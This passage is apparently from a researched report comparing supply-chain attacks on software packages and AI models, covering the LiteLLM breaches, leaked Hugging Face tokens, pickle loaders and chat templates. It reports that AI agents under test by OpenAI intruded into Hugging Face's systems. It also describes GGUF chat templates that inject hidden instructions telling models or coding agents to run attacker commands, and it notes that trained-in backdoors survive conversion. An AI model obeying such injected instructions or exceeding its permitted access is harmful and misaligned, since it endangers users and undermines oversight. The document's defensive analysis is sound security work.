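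On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used that key to enter the tool. The tool held a GitHub token so that the agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and was unrestricted, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. GitHub did not ask for a second authentication factor, because it issues this type of token only after the user has supplied one.

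The attacker then obtained the tokens of two engineers and could use them to disguise malicious changes as ordinary proposals that a colleague had approved. But when the attacker tried to make the release process fetch LiteLLM from a different repository, strict approval rules blocked the change. The attacker then used the owner's token to override those rules, which increased the risk of being noticed.

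A LiteLLM release normally requires an authorised engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. That week, LiteLLM had temporarily allowed any two engineers to do both jobs so that it could publish fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang notes that an attacker with the owner's token could also have switched off the original requirement, though this would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

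On 21 October LiteLLM's official pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. As Park points out, the source code labelled v1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, because the pipeline had built the package from the attacker's repository. The signature was genuine, but it confirmed only that the package came from LiteLLM's pipeline.

LiteLLM learned of the problem shortly before 13:00 UTC, about 80 minutes after the upload, and had the PyPI release frozen by 13:23. The Docker images stayed available for almost another hour while the company woke the people with access to the image registry.

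| Attack | What the attacker used | How the release reached PyPI | Time on PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, 4–5 December 2024 | A corrupted build cache | Through the project's workflow | About 12 hours and 1 hour |
| Ultralytics, 7 December 2024 | An old PyPI token | Direct upload | About 8 hours for the first version |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A PyPI token exposed through Trivy | Direct upload | 2 hours 32 minutes |
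| LiteLLM, October 2026 | GitHub tokens of the owner and two engineers | Through the project's workflow | 1 hour 43 minutes |

### Downloads and confirmed breaches

Wiz put the number of downloads in October at about 49,000. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites this figure and says the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. The download count cannot establish that because, as Park explains, it includes mirrors and automated build systems. The count can also understate the attack's reach, because a company may download a package once and copy it to many machines.

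By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach connected with the release, but some of the stolen credentials had certainly been useful to the attacker. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use. Criminals use such accounts to run AI models at the victim's expense, which Wiz calls LLMjacking. The attack therefore had real victims, but the evidence does not show how many.

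It also suggests a stronger interest in AI than TeamPCP showed in March. Wang found that the attacker had searched LiteLLM's own systems mainly for keys to paid AI services. Nobody has publicly identified this attacker, but Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack.

The October downloads averaged about 475 a minute, compared with about 780 in March. The fall could reflect more users pinning their versions, the time of day, or a change in LiteLLM's popularity. PyPI's calculation for March relied on the normal rate of installs, which the October reports don't give.

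### Leaked Hugging Face tokens

Hugging Face also issues access tokens. Anyone with a token that has write permission for a model's repository can change its files, and people who download the model without requesting a specific commit will receive the changed files. Model owners can upload finished files directly, so the attacker does not have to corrupt a build system.

Such tokens have leaked in large numbers. In November 2023 Lasso Security, whose researcher later registered the huggingface-cli package, searched for them in public code on GitHub and Hugging Face. SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using ‘Hugging Face’ AI Tools Put at Risk* reports that Lasso found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. The tokens of 655 users had write permission, and 77 of these could change organisations' repositories. Some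 gave full control over accounts whose models had millions of downloads.

Lasso informed the owners, many of whom revoked their tokens at once. Hugging Face withdrew an older type of organisation token, so holders could no longer change the affected repositories but could still read them. These measures dealt with the tokens Lasso had found, but developers could still paste new ones into their code.

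That happened again in 2025. Tenable (2025), a security company, found a privileged Hugging Face token in the public code of a project on GitHub. The token put three organisations at risk: llms-lab, LongVa and Evo-LMM. Tenable asked the project for a security contact in April and May. When it got no response, it tried to reach the maintainers by proposing a change to the code. It also advised users to treat all models from the three organisations as untrusted until somebody fixed the problem.

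Tokens can also leak from the hub's own systems. In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting AI apps, and suspected that the intruder had seen some of the secrets that developers store there so their apps can use other services. According to Dataconomy (2024), the company revoked the compromised tokens and recommended fine-grained ones, which limit what the holder can do. That advice would have helped in LiteLLM's October attack, because a GitHub token restricted to proposing code changes would not have given the attacker control of the whole organisation.

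After a token theft, a model is harder to check for tampering than a package. LiteLLM responded to the March attack by comparing 20 earlier PyPI releases with their source code, and all 20 matched. A model's owner has no readable source to compare with the weights, and retraining would be expensive and might not produce identical weights. The owner can compare file hashes with those of a trusted copy, but only if one exists.

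### The model-conversion service

Hugging Face offers a service that converts models from pickle to safetensors, so that people can load them without the risk of running hidden code. When a user submits a model, an official bot called SFConvertbot sends the converted files to the model's repository as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* that an attacker could take over this service by submitting a malicious model for conversion. The attacker could then alter any model that passed through the service and send pull requests in the bot's name to any repository on the platform. Any user could request the conversion of a public model, according to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024), so an attacker would not have had to wait for its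 owner to do so. If owners submitted a private model, the attacker might also have been able to steal their access token.

Like the build system in the Ultralytics attack, the service turned one set of files into another that users would trust. Owners still had to accept the bot's pull requests, but this was a weak check against an altered model. A new weights file is a long series of numbers, so owners could not read it as they would a change to source code, and they would have had little reason to suspect a request from Hugging Face's own bot.

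The Hacker News called the attack hypothetically possible and did not report that anyone had used it against real models.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 intruders got into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the computers that process uploaded data. The conversion service had been vulnerable for much the same reason, since it also opened strangers' files on Hugging Face's own machines. PyPI is less exposed to this danger because developers build their packages before uploading them.

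The intruders obtained credentials and reached several internal systems. Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked its published packages and container images and declared them clean. The packages include the transformers library, through which an attacker could have reached the users of many models at once.

Hugging Face said it had verified that its software packages were clean, but for the models it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. There were nearly three million public model repositories at the time, and most belonged to other people.

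A fuller report followed on 27 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on it, stresses the difference between gaining access and changing something. The intruders had write permissions, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit, workflow change, container image or package that had gone out through its software supply chain. Since the intruders had those permissions, their aims may partly explain why they changed nothing.

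The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI had been testing for hacking ability. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, an unusual aim that gave them no obvious reason to alter public models. A criminal with the same access might have tried to alter them, so the outcome in July is poor evidence that Hugging Face's defences would prevent that.

### Whether anyone has replaced an established model's files

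No attacker is known to have replaced the files of an established model in these Hugging Face incidents. Lasso, Tenable and HiddenLayer described what an attacker could have done. The malicious repositories of 2026 were new, such as the fake OpenAI model that HiddenLayer found. Attackers have, however, repeatedly published malicious packages through genuine projects.

This may be partly because attackers have easier options. Publishing a fake model from a new account takes little work, whereas stealing an owner's token takes more effort or luck. Attackers may also gain less from hijacking a model than a package, because replacing a safetensors file lets them alter the model's behaviour but not insert a password-stealing program.

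But such an attack could also have gone unnoticed. In March, users discovered the malicious LiteLLM release within 80 minutes because it ran a program on their machines. Altered weights need not run any program, and users of a model that misbehaves only on rare inputs would see little to report. The lack of a documented case is therefore stronger evidence against attacks that replace a model with one that runs malicious code, which people might have caught, than against attacks that alter only the weights.

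Attackers have certainly had the opportunity, since Lasso found 77 usable tokens for organisations' repositories in a single investigation. Hugging Face keeps a history of each repository, which can show a user that the weights have changed since an earlier download, but not whether the owner made the change or somebody else used the owner's token.

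## When the code runs: on installation, import or loading

Anyone who uses a package runs its code sooner or later, but a pretrained model can work without including any code. To attack people through a model, an attacker therefore needs either a file format or library setting that lets the model run code, or a person or program that will run a command the model supplies.

### How early a package can run code

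Some packages run code during installation. An npm package can include a script that npm runs after unpacking the files, and in April 2026 an attacker used this in a malicious package named js-logger-pack. VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face for both payload delivery and stolen-data* describes a hidden installation script that fetched further programs from a public Hugging Face repository. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, adds that newer versions of the package also stored the stolen data in private datasets on the site. Although the attack used Hugging Face for storage, it came through the package, and victims did not load any model.

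With pip, the danger during installation depends on the kind of file. pip unpacks a wheel without running anything from it, but a source distribution can contain a build script, which pip runs on the developer's machine. Sometimes pip has to run part of the build to learn a package's dependencies, so even a version that pip later rejects may already have run code.

After installation, an attacker's code can run when a program imports the package, because Python then executes the package's code. An attacker can also set code to run whenever Python starts, as in one of the malicious LiteLLM versions in March 2026. Neither npm nor pip flags any of this as unusual, because developers install packages to run their code.

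Downloading a model only copies files, so a cautious user can download a suspicious model, inspect its files and delete it without running any of its code. Few people work this way, because `from_pretrained` downloads and loads the model in a single call. Even so, download counts are a worse measure of harm for a malicious model than for a malicious npm package with an installation script, which has probably run on most of the machines that installed the package.

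### Why loading a pickle can run code

A program that saves a trained network has to store its numbers, along with which numbers belong together, the shape of each table of numbers and the kind of object to build from them. Python's pickle format stores all this as a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries out those instructions in order when it loads the file.

Most of these instructions are harmless steps such as "take this number" or "put these items in a list". Others import a function by name and call it. A legitimate file might call a function that arranges numbers into a table of the right shape, but a malicious file can call one that starts another program. Python's ordinary pickle loader calls either one, so anyone who can write the file can choose what the loading computer does.

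The loader also starts running the file before checking all of it. As the security company ReversingLabs explains, it carries out each instruction as it reaches it and stops only at the end or at an instruction it cannot read. If loading fails halfway through, the instructions before the error have already run, possibly including ones that launched an attacker's program.

This matters because pickle has long been the usual format for PyTorch models. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* calls it the default for PyTorch weights and recommends loading pickles only from trusted people and organisations. Banning every pickle that contains function calls would also block legitimate files, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious. According to ReversingLabs, the company considered banning pickle or doing nothing, but decided to allow the format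 while trying to make it safer.

PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, warns that "Pytorch models are programs" and equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code. It recommends distributing a model's weights separately from its Python code.

Safetensors makes that separation part of the file format. A safetensors file starts by listing the name, shape, number type and position of each table of numbers, and the numbers follow. The loader copies them into memory, and the format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. As Düzgün points out, the loader also rejects a file if the tables do not fill it exactly, which leaves no unused space where somebody could put a program. Pyrastra's *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation*, a post on a personal blog, reports that Hugging Face's main libraries already use safetensors by default.

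No such format could replace packages. A model can do without its own code because the library supplies the code, but a package without code would be useless.

### The pickle models of February 2025

In February 2025 ReversingLabs described two Hugging Face models that contained malicious pickles. In both, the harmful instructions came at the start of the file. They connected to a fixed internet address and let whoever controlled it send commands to the victim's computer.

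The two models were probably tests. Neither imitated a well-known model, and one had a name made up only of zeros. PyTorch's default loading function could not open the files as uploaded. ReversingLabs also thought they looked more like a trial of a method than a campaign, and it reported no victims. It notified Hugging Face on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed the models in less than 24 hours.

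The case does show that somebody was trying out pickle attacks on the public hub, outside a research laboratory. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* had investigated an earlier sign of this, a malicious model on the same hub.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch 2.6 loads pickles with a restricted loader unless the user chooses otherwise. *Weekly Project News* dates the release to 29 January 2025, only days after ReversingLabs' report to Hugging Face, though PyTorch had planned the change long before. Earlier versions already had this loader, but users had to turn it on by setting `weights_only=True`, and since version 2.4 PyTorch had been warning them that the default would change.

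The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explains in *BC-Breaking Change* that the restricted loader still follows the instructions in the file, but imports nothing and calls only functions on an approved list. The list covers what PyTorch needs to rebuild ordinary tables of weights. If a file calls for any other function, loading stops with an error.

The post cites a recent attack on large training runs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as a reason for concern. An intern had put malicious instructions into checkpoints, among other things. Avoiding strangers' models would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker worked at the company.

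The new default caused problems for some legitimate users. A checkpoint that holds only weights loads as before, but one that holds an entire model object, with its class and structure, now fails to load. If a checkpoint includes other kinds of data, such as NumPy arrays, the user may have to approve individual functions. The quickest workaround is to set `weights_only=False`, which restores the old behaviour and its danger.

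Libraries can make that choice for their users. After the change broke loading in fairseq, Facebook's library for language and speech models, a contributor named vviitani-amd proposed adding `weights_only=False` to its loading calls to restore the old behaviour. If a library does this, its users get unrestricted loading even with a recent version of PyTorch and without changing the setting themselves.

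PyTorch announced the new default as an important security improvement, but mikaylagawarecki's expectation that it would "incrementally improve" safety turned out to be the better description. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a vulnerability record published in April, describes a flaw in version 2.5.1 and earlier that let an attacker run commands through a malicious model even with the restriction on. Version 2.6.0 had already fixed the flaw, so people who relied on the new default were safe from it, but those who had turned on the restriction in an older version were not.

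A second flaw did affect the new default. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a malicious checkpoint could corrupt the computer's memory and might then run code, until PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. An approved list of functions offers little protection here because the error is in the loader itself. A safetensors loader could also have errors, but its task is much simpler, so there are fewer places for them.

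### What a user permits by allowing repository code

To run a model, a computer needs the model's weights and code for its architecture, the series of calculations that turns an input into an output. The transformers library includes this code for many architectures, such as Llama and Qwen2. If a laboratory publishes a new architecture before the library supports it, it can put its own Python files in the model's repository and name them in the configuration file. The library then fetches these files and uses them in place of built-in code.

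By default, transformers blocks this, and the user has to permit it by adding `trust_remote_code=True` to the call that loads the model. The setting lets ordinary Python code run with all the rights of the user's own program, without checking whether the code can be trusted. The code can read files, copy cloud credentials, contact other computers and install software. It can do all this before the library has read any weights, so storing them as safetensors makes no difference.

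Unless the loading call specifies a commit, the permission also covers Python files changed after the user read them. ThreatRoundup therefore advises people to read the files and then specify the commit they read.

Allowing code from a model repository to run gives an attacker the same powers as importing a package, but transformers requires explicit permission first. Users of well-supported models can refuse without losing anything, whereas refusing to run a package's code would mean not using the package.

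PyTorch's torch.hub loads models together with their code, usually from GitHub. It used to print only a warning before running code from unfamiliar repositories. According to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*, torch.hub now asks the user to confirm unless the repository is on a trusted list. Nobody can answer that prompt when a script runs unattended, so whoever writes the script has to decide in advance whether to trust the repository.

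### Flaws that bypassed the permission

The setting protects users only if the library enforces it, and in 2026 researchers reported flaws that made it ineffective in two Hugging Face libraries.

The first was in transformers. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* reports that a malicious model could run an attacker's code, without warning, on the computer of anyone who loaded it, even if that person had not allowed repository code. The flaw affected versions from 4.56.0 onward if the optional kernels package was installed. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 on 4 March, about six months after the first affected release.

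Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, repeats Pluto Security's figure of about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions. The number of people at risk was certainly far lower, because the danger arose only if somebody who also had the kernels package loaded a malicious model. Kernels had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% as many. Pluto Security replies that kernels is common on servers with graphics processors, which often hold valuable credentials, and that some ready-made installations include it. This is a good reason to take the flaw seriously, but 232 million is still not a sensible estimate of exposure. Underhill describes demonstrations of the attack but no real victims.

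Many users were slow to install the fix. Nearly three months after it came out, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of transformers downloads, or 7 to 8 million a week. Pluto Security blames the release notes, which mentioned the fix only briefly. Some of these downloads probably also came from projects that had pinned transformers to a specific version, which keeps out malicious new releases but also delays security fixes.

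The second group of flaws was in diffusers, a library for models that generate images. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, describes research that the security company Zafran published on 27 July. Three flaws let a malicious repository run code when a user loaded a model in the ordinary way, even though the user had not given permission for the code to run. Hugging Face had already corrected them in diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May, by moving the permission check to the step that loads the code. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, and Hugging Face's security team acknowledged it.

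All of these flaws were in packages, and users could remove them only by installing a newer version. An old copy of transformers can still endanger someone who picks models carefully and refuses to run repository code. No change to the weight format would have prevented this.

### Keras layers and chat templates

Models built with Keras, another neural-network library, can also contain code. A Keras model consists of layers, each of which performs one step of the calculation. Most layers are standard, but a Lambda layer holds a Python function that the model's author wrote. The saved file can include this function, which may run when somebody else loads or uses the model. In a post about its scanners, Hugging Face names Lambda layers as a way to run arbitrary code. Keras's current file format has a safe mode that blocks these functions from loading unless the user turns it off.

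Chat templates are also small programs, though a language model's user may never notice them. A template might put a marker before each message to show whether the user or the model wrote it. This requires logic such as "for each message" and "if this message came from the user", which template authors write in Jinja, a template language.

Düzgün notes that models in formats other than GGUF have the same kind of template in a separate file, so choosing safetensors does not avoid the template. The template runs before every reply, unlike a pickle's instructions, which run once during loading.

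The program that runs a template determines whether the template can do more than arrange text. Most people open GGUF files with C++ programs such as llama.cpp. These process templates in a restricted engine without access to Python, so a template cannot start another program. The transformers library uses Python but confines templates to a sandbox. ThreatRoundup warns that some servers process templates with ordinary Jinja and no sandbox, where a malicious template may be able to run code.

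The table compares these possibilities, leaving aside the loader flaws described above.

| Component | Can code supplied with it run? | What the user must do first |
|---|---|---|
| npm package with an installation script | Yes | Install it with such scripts enabled |
| Python source distribution | Yes | Install it |
| Python wheel | Yes | Import it or, in some cases, just start Python |
| Pickle file, unrestricted loader | Yes | Load it with PyTorch older than 2.6, or with the restriction off |
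| Pickle file, restricted loader | No, only functions on the approved list | Nothing the user does by default runs the attacker's code |
| Safetensors file | No | Not applicable |
| Repository code | Yes | Allow it and load the model |
| Keras model with a Lambda layer | Yes | Turn off safe mode, or use an old version or format without that protection |
| Chat template, restricted engine | Only logic that arranges text | Send the model a message |
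| Chat template, ordinary Jinja | Possibly any code | Send the model a message |

The middle column is "yes" in every row for packages, but for models it is "yes" mainly where the software is old or somebody has switched off a protection.

### The fake Llama model of November 2026

The fake model llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which an AI agent published on 24 November, is a good test of these protections because it combined several attack routes. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's report, the repository contained malicious Python files for users who allowed repository code, two malicious pickles, and a chat template designed to break out of the template engine.

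Current default settings would have stopped all three. The Python files could not run without permission, the restricted loader in PyTorch 2.6 and later blocked the pickles, and the sandbox in transformers blocked the template. The attack could succeed only against someone who allowed repository code, used an unrestricted loader or ran a server without a template sandbox.

The model also had no legitimate need for repository code, because transformers already supports Llama models. The same is true of the fake Qwen2 models that Pluto Security found in October. A request to run repository code is a warning sign when the architecture is already well supported, although it is normal for a new one.

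The malicious code collected credentials, mainly from servers. It read the settings of the container it was running in, where companies often keep passwords and keys, and looked for a token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. It then sent what it found to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. An administrator could have mistaken this traffic for ordinary use of Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup suggests blocking uploads to Hugging Face from servers that load models, while still allowing downloads.

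The attacker is the only known victim. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it, apparently as a test, and published the agent's OpenAI key and database password. The account's second fake had no weights. Its code searched for the storage folders and database settings of what looked like one particular system for running models, which suggests that the attacker had a specific target.

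### Models that get someone else to run the code

Programs such as llama.cpp could load the five malicious GGUF models from Düzgün's scan without running any of the attackers' software on the computer. Instead, the attackers used the models' chat templates to add instructions to the conversation, and the user could not see these instructions in the chat window.

Two of the models came from an account named Mir2k. Their files also contained a Windows trojan, a hidden program that gives an attacker control of the computer. It was stored in a part of the file that model-running programs ignore. The template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. According to Cornelißen, the trojan could, among other things, steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam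 and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

The other three models, from an account named timdedid, targeted coding agents, which are programs that let a language model write software and run commands. When the user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün could not obtain a copy of the script, so what it did is unknown.

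ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) breaks down the 2,428 downloads into 1,946 for the two Mir2k models and 482 for the three timdedid models. Mir2k uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and added the malicious instructions only on 26 November, the day before Düzgün recorded the counts. Many of the 1,946 downloads therefore probably contained the trojan but nothing that would prompt anyone to start it.

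Cornelißen stresses that loading a Mir2k file is not enough to start the trojan, since a person has to run the command. In this respect the attack resembles the fake OpenAI model from May, whose description included instructions to run a script. The main difference is that the Mir2k command appears in the model's answer to a user's own question. People who would ignore an odd command in a stranger's instructions may be less suspicious of it there.

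The timdedid models are harder to classify. If an agent is allowed to run commands without asking, nobody has to approve the script between the user's question and the script starting. The outcome for the victim is much the same as with a malicious package, because ordinary use of the component runs a stranger's program on their computer. But this attack is less certain to work than a malicious pickle, whose instructions run every time an unrestricted loader reads them. The model may not follow the inserted instruction, and the agent needs permission to carry it out.

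The agent attack is best treated as running code during use. The agent's permissions allow the code to run, as `trust_remote_code` does during loading. Safetensors and restricted loaders don't help, because the attack needs only a chat template and a model that follows it. A user can prevent it by requiring approval for each command, or by confining the agent to an environment where a downloaded script can do little damage.

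The method was already known. Düzgün credits Pillar Security with demonstrating hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and cites a 2026 study by Fogel and colleagues that tested such attacks on 18 models and four programs for running them. Those were laboratory tests, but the timdedid and Mir2k models are evidence that attackers have begun to use the method on a public hub. Nobody has confirmed that an agent or a person ran any of the commands.

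## What passes to dependent packages and derived models

A malicious package or model can also reach people who never chose it. Package managers install transitive dependencies automatically, and many models on Hugging Face are adaptations of other models. But pip fetches each dependency as a separate package, while most derived models contain an altered copy of the original.

### Packages that arrive with other packages

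Researchers measure this exposure as package reach, the number of other packages that depend on a given package directly or indirectly. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) found that the average npm package reached about 230 others in 2018. The package event-stream, which an attacker compromised later that year, reached 5,466, and 1,165 other packages reached at least as many.

*I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) found that each of the five PyPI packages with the greatest reach affected between 28,000 and 32,000 others within five steps. If the packages along the way don't specify a version, anyone who updates their dependencies can receive a new release.

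*PyPitfall* (2025) counted in the other direction, from a package to everything it needs. The 378,573 PyPI packages it covered had an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 transitive ones. The transitive figure counts a package once for each dependency path that leads to it, so an installation involves far fewer separate packages. The build tool setuptools appeared 7.3 million times, or about 19 times per package studied. Even so, a developer who reads a package's dependency list will often see only part of what pip installs.

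Reach counts the packages that a malicious release could get into, rather than the people it could affect. The actual spread may be smaller, because a lock file or a strict version condition can keep the release out. The npm figures also leave out tools that only a package's own developers need, because npm does not install those for ordinary users. An attack on such a tool can still affect the developers, who hold the credentials for publishing.

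### The Shai-Hulud worm

In September 2025, malware on npm used such credentials to spread by itself. Trend Micro traces the outbreak to a phishing email, disguised as an npm security alert, that tricked a developer into revealing login details. The attackers then used the developer's account to publish a malicious package.

When somebody installed an infected package, the malware searched the computer for credentials. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes how the malware then logged in to npm as the compromised developer, added its code to other packages and published the infected versions. Anyone who installed one of those versions also received the malware. If that person maintained npm packages, the malware could spread through them in the same way without further work by the attackers.

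The malware also posted stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories named Shai-Hulud. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later CISA put the number at over 500. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*, which covers a second wave, gives over 700 for the first. The total probably rose because investigators kept finding infected packages. ReversingLabs lists a descendant of the worm among the 2026 attacks on RubyGems.

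Shai-Hulud could therefore spread to packages that did not depend on the one where it started, if a developer installed an infected package and could publish others. Each newly infected package then exposed its own dependents, which is why CISA told organisations to search their lock files for packages nested deep in the dependency tree.

The worm relied on code that ran during installation. A model stored as safetensors contains no such code, so it cannot copy itself into other models, and somebody has to make each derived model.

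### Model family trees on Hugging Face

Developers derive models in four main ways. They can fine-tune a model by training its weights further on new examples, quantise it by storing the weights less precisely to save memory, merge the weights of several models into one, or train an adapter to go on top of an unchanged model. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a publisher can name the original, or base, model in the new repository's metadata, and the hub then detects which of the four relationships applies.

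Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used this metadata to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. The tree of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 contained 147 models over five generations. IBM's original had 18 direct descendants, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. In general, quantised copies and adapters are far less likely than fine-tuned models to have other models built from them. Many trees consist mostly of models derived directly from one original, but some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

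Most derived models come from a small number of base models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that 98,436 of them, or 90%, derived from just 161 base models. An unwanted behaviour in one of those 161 could therefore pass to many other models. But 42.8% of the base models in the study were fine-tuned from another model, so a user who checks only the named base may miss the original model.

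Derived models also account for a large share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to models fine-tuned on examples of desired answers, 16% to models that had more general training and 4% to quantised models. In a further breakdown, models that had been through two or more rounds of changes account for 7% of downloads.

All these trees are incomplete, because they depend on publishers naming the base model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have one listed. Packages rarely have this gap, because pip needs the dependency list to install them, whereas a fine-tuned model works without any record of where it came from. Laufer and colleagues also found that descriptions get shorter with each generation, with a parent's description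 about twice as long as its child's on average.

Horwitz and colleagues propose recovering missing links between models from their weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that a program can compare them to predict which model came from which. The small change is also a reason to expect a derived model to keep much of what its parent learned, including anything harmful.

### What each kind of derivative keeps

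A fully fine-tuned model contains a complete set of weights, most of them close to the original values. People who download it normally never contact the original repository. A quantised copy also contains a complete set of weights, but they are rounded. Hugging Face recommends publishing quantised copies in a separate repository and linking them to the original through metadata. The link helps people find the original but does not update the copy.

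A merged model is harder to trace because it has two or more parents. The developer calculates each new weight from the parents' corresponding weights, for instance by averaging them. The merged model may keep, weaken or lose a behaviour that one parent had. Merging is mainly done with language models, where Horwitz and colleagues found it about 35 times as common as in computer vision.

Adapters work more like packages. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains that a saved adapter contains the newly trained weights and a configuration file, but not the base model. In one example from Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the adapter weights for a base model with about 350 million parameters take up 6.3 MB. When a user loads an adapter, the transformers library reads the base model's name from the configuration, loads that model and then adds the adapter.

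| Derivative | What it copies | What the user's computer fetches from the original | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | All the weights, then adjusts them | Normally nothing | The exact original values |
| Quantised copy | All the weights, rounded | Normally nothing | Some numerical precision |
| Merged model | A combination of several models' weights | Normally nothing | Each parent's separate weights |
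| Adapter | None of the frozen base weights | The whole base model | Nothing, since the base stays intact |

The table covers only weights. Developers who fine-tune or quantise a model usually copy its tokenizer files and chat template too, so a malicious template can pass to the new version even if that version's weights are clean.

Normally nothing passes to a derived model, but models that need repository code are an exception. A fine-tuned model's configuration can refer to Python files in the original model's repository instead of including its own copy. A user who allows repository code to run then runs whatever the original model's owner has published there, even though the weights come from someone else.

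### What a data-only format removes

If a developer loads a malicious pickle with an unrestricted loader, the attacker's program may run on the developer's machine. If the developer then fine-tunes the model and saves it as safetensors, only the tables of numbers are written to the new file, so people who download the fine-tuned model are safe from that program.

Converting a model's weights to safetensors does not change their values, so a backdoor trained into the original model remains. Further training does not reliably remove it.

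Many derived models are not even converted to safetensors. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged as unsafe. Of these, 136 were the base for 419 derived models, 43 of which the database had also flagged. One flagged model, the text classifier lxyuan/distilbert-student, had 24 fine-tuned versions, of which only four used safetensors. Several of the others triggered warnings about their pickle files, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the vulnerability may have spread to them.

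That is possible, but a pickle-based descendant may not contain its parent's malicious instructions. When a developer saves fine-tuned weights, PyTorch normally writes a new pickle from the tables in memory, without the instructions that ran when the old file was loaded. The old instructions survive if somebody copies the original file. The flags on the 43 descendants therefore don't prove that they inherited malware. A flag also doesn't prove that a model is malicious, since the flagged model that appeared most often in code on GitHub was one of Hugging Face's own test models. The count of 43 could also be too low, because scanners had not examined most of the 24 versions of distilbert-student.

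According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, `from_pretrained` loads the safetensors version of a model if it is available, so a publisher who adds that version protects even users who never think about file formats.

### Packages with models inside

In May 2025 an attacker combined the two supply chains by putting malicious models inside PyPI packages. ReversingLabs found three packages that posed as tools for Alibaba's AI services, and two of the packages contained a PyTorch model. The model's pickle instructions collected the user's name, the computer's network address, the developer's Git settings and the name of the user's organisation. The malware looked for the organisation's name in the settings of a meeting application popular in China, so the likely targets were Chinese developers.

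The packages were on PyPI for less than 24 hours and had about 1,600 downloads. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025) describes the same campaign but names only two packages. ReversingLabs reports that the model loaded as soon as the package was installed, whereas OSV's *MAL-2025-5094* (2025) records that it loaded on import. OSV's account fits the other evidence better, because the loading code was in `__init__.py`, which Python runs when a program imports the package. Some of the downloads may therefore never have led to an infection.

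The victims installed what looked like an ordinary package, and its code loaded the model without their choosing to. They could not count on PyTorch's restricted loader, because the package's author wrote the loading call. ReversingLabs thinks the attacker used a model file because security tools were only beginning to look for malicious code in such files. The package otherwise worked like any other malicious package, and the attack is not evidence that attackers had tampered with a model on a hub.

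Legitimate software can also pass on flagged models. Nguyen and colleagues found references to 68 of them in the code of 111 GitHub repositories that publish packages. The repositories had produced 185 packages, mostly container images such as LiteLLM's Docker image. A reference in the source code does not prove that the finished image loads the model, but anyone who runs the image would have little reason to check for a flagged model.

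Models can also depend on packages. To load an adapter through transformers, users must install the PEFT library, and Hugging Face's instructions give the command `pip install -U peft`, which fetches the newest version. Users may also have to install other packages that the repository's code imports. Someone who has picked a model carefully can therefore still be exposed to a hijacked package and all of its transitive dependencies.

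### Whether models update automatically

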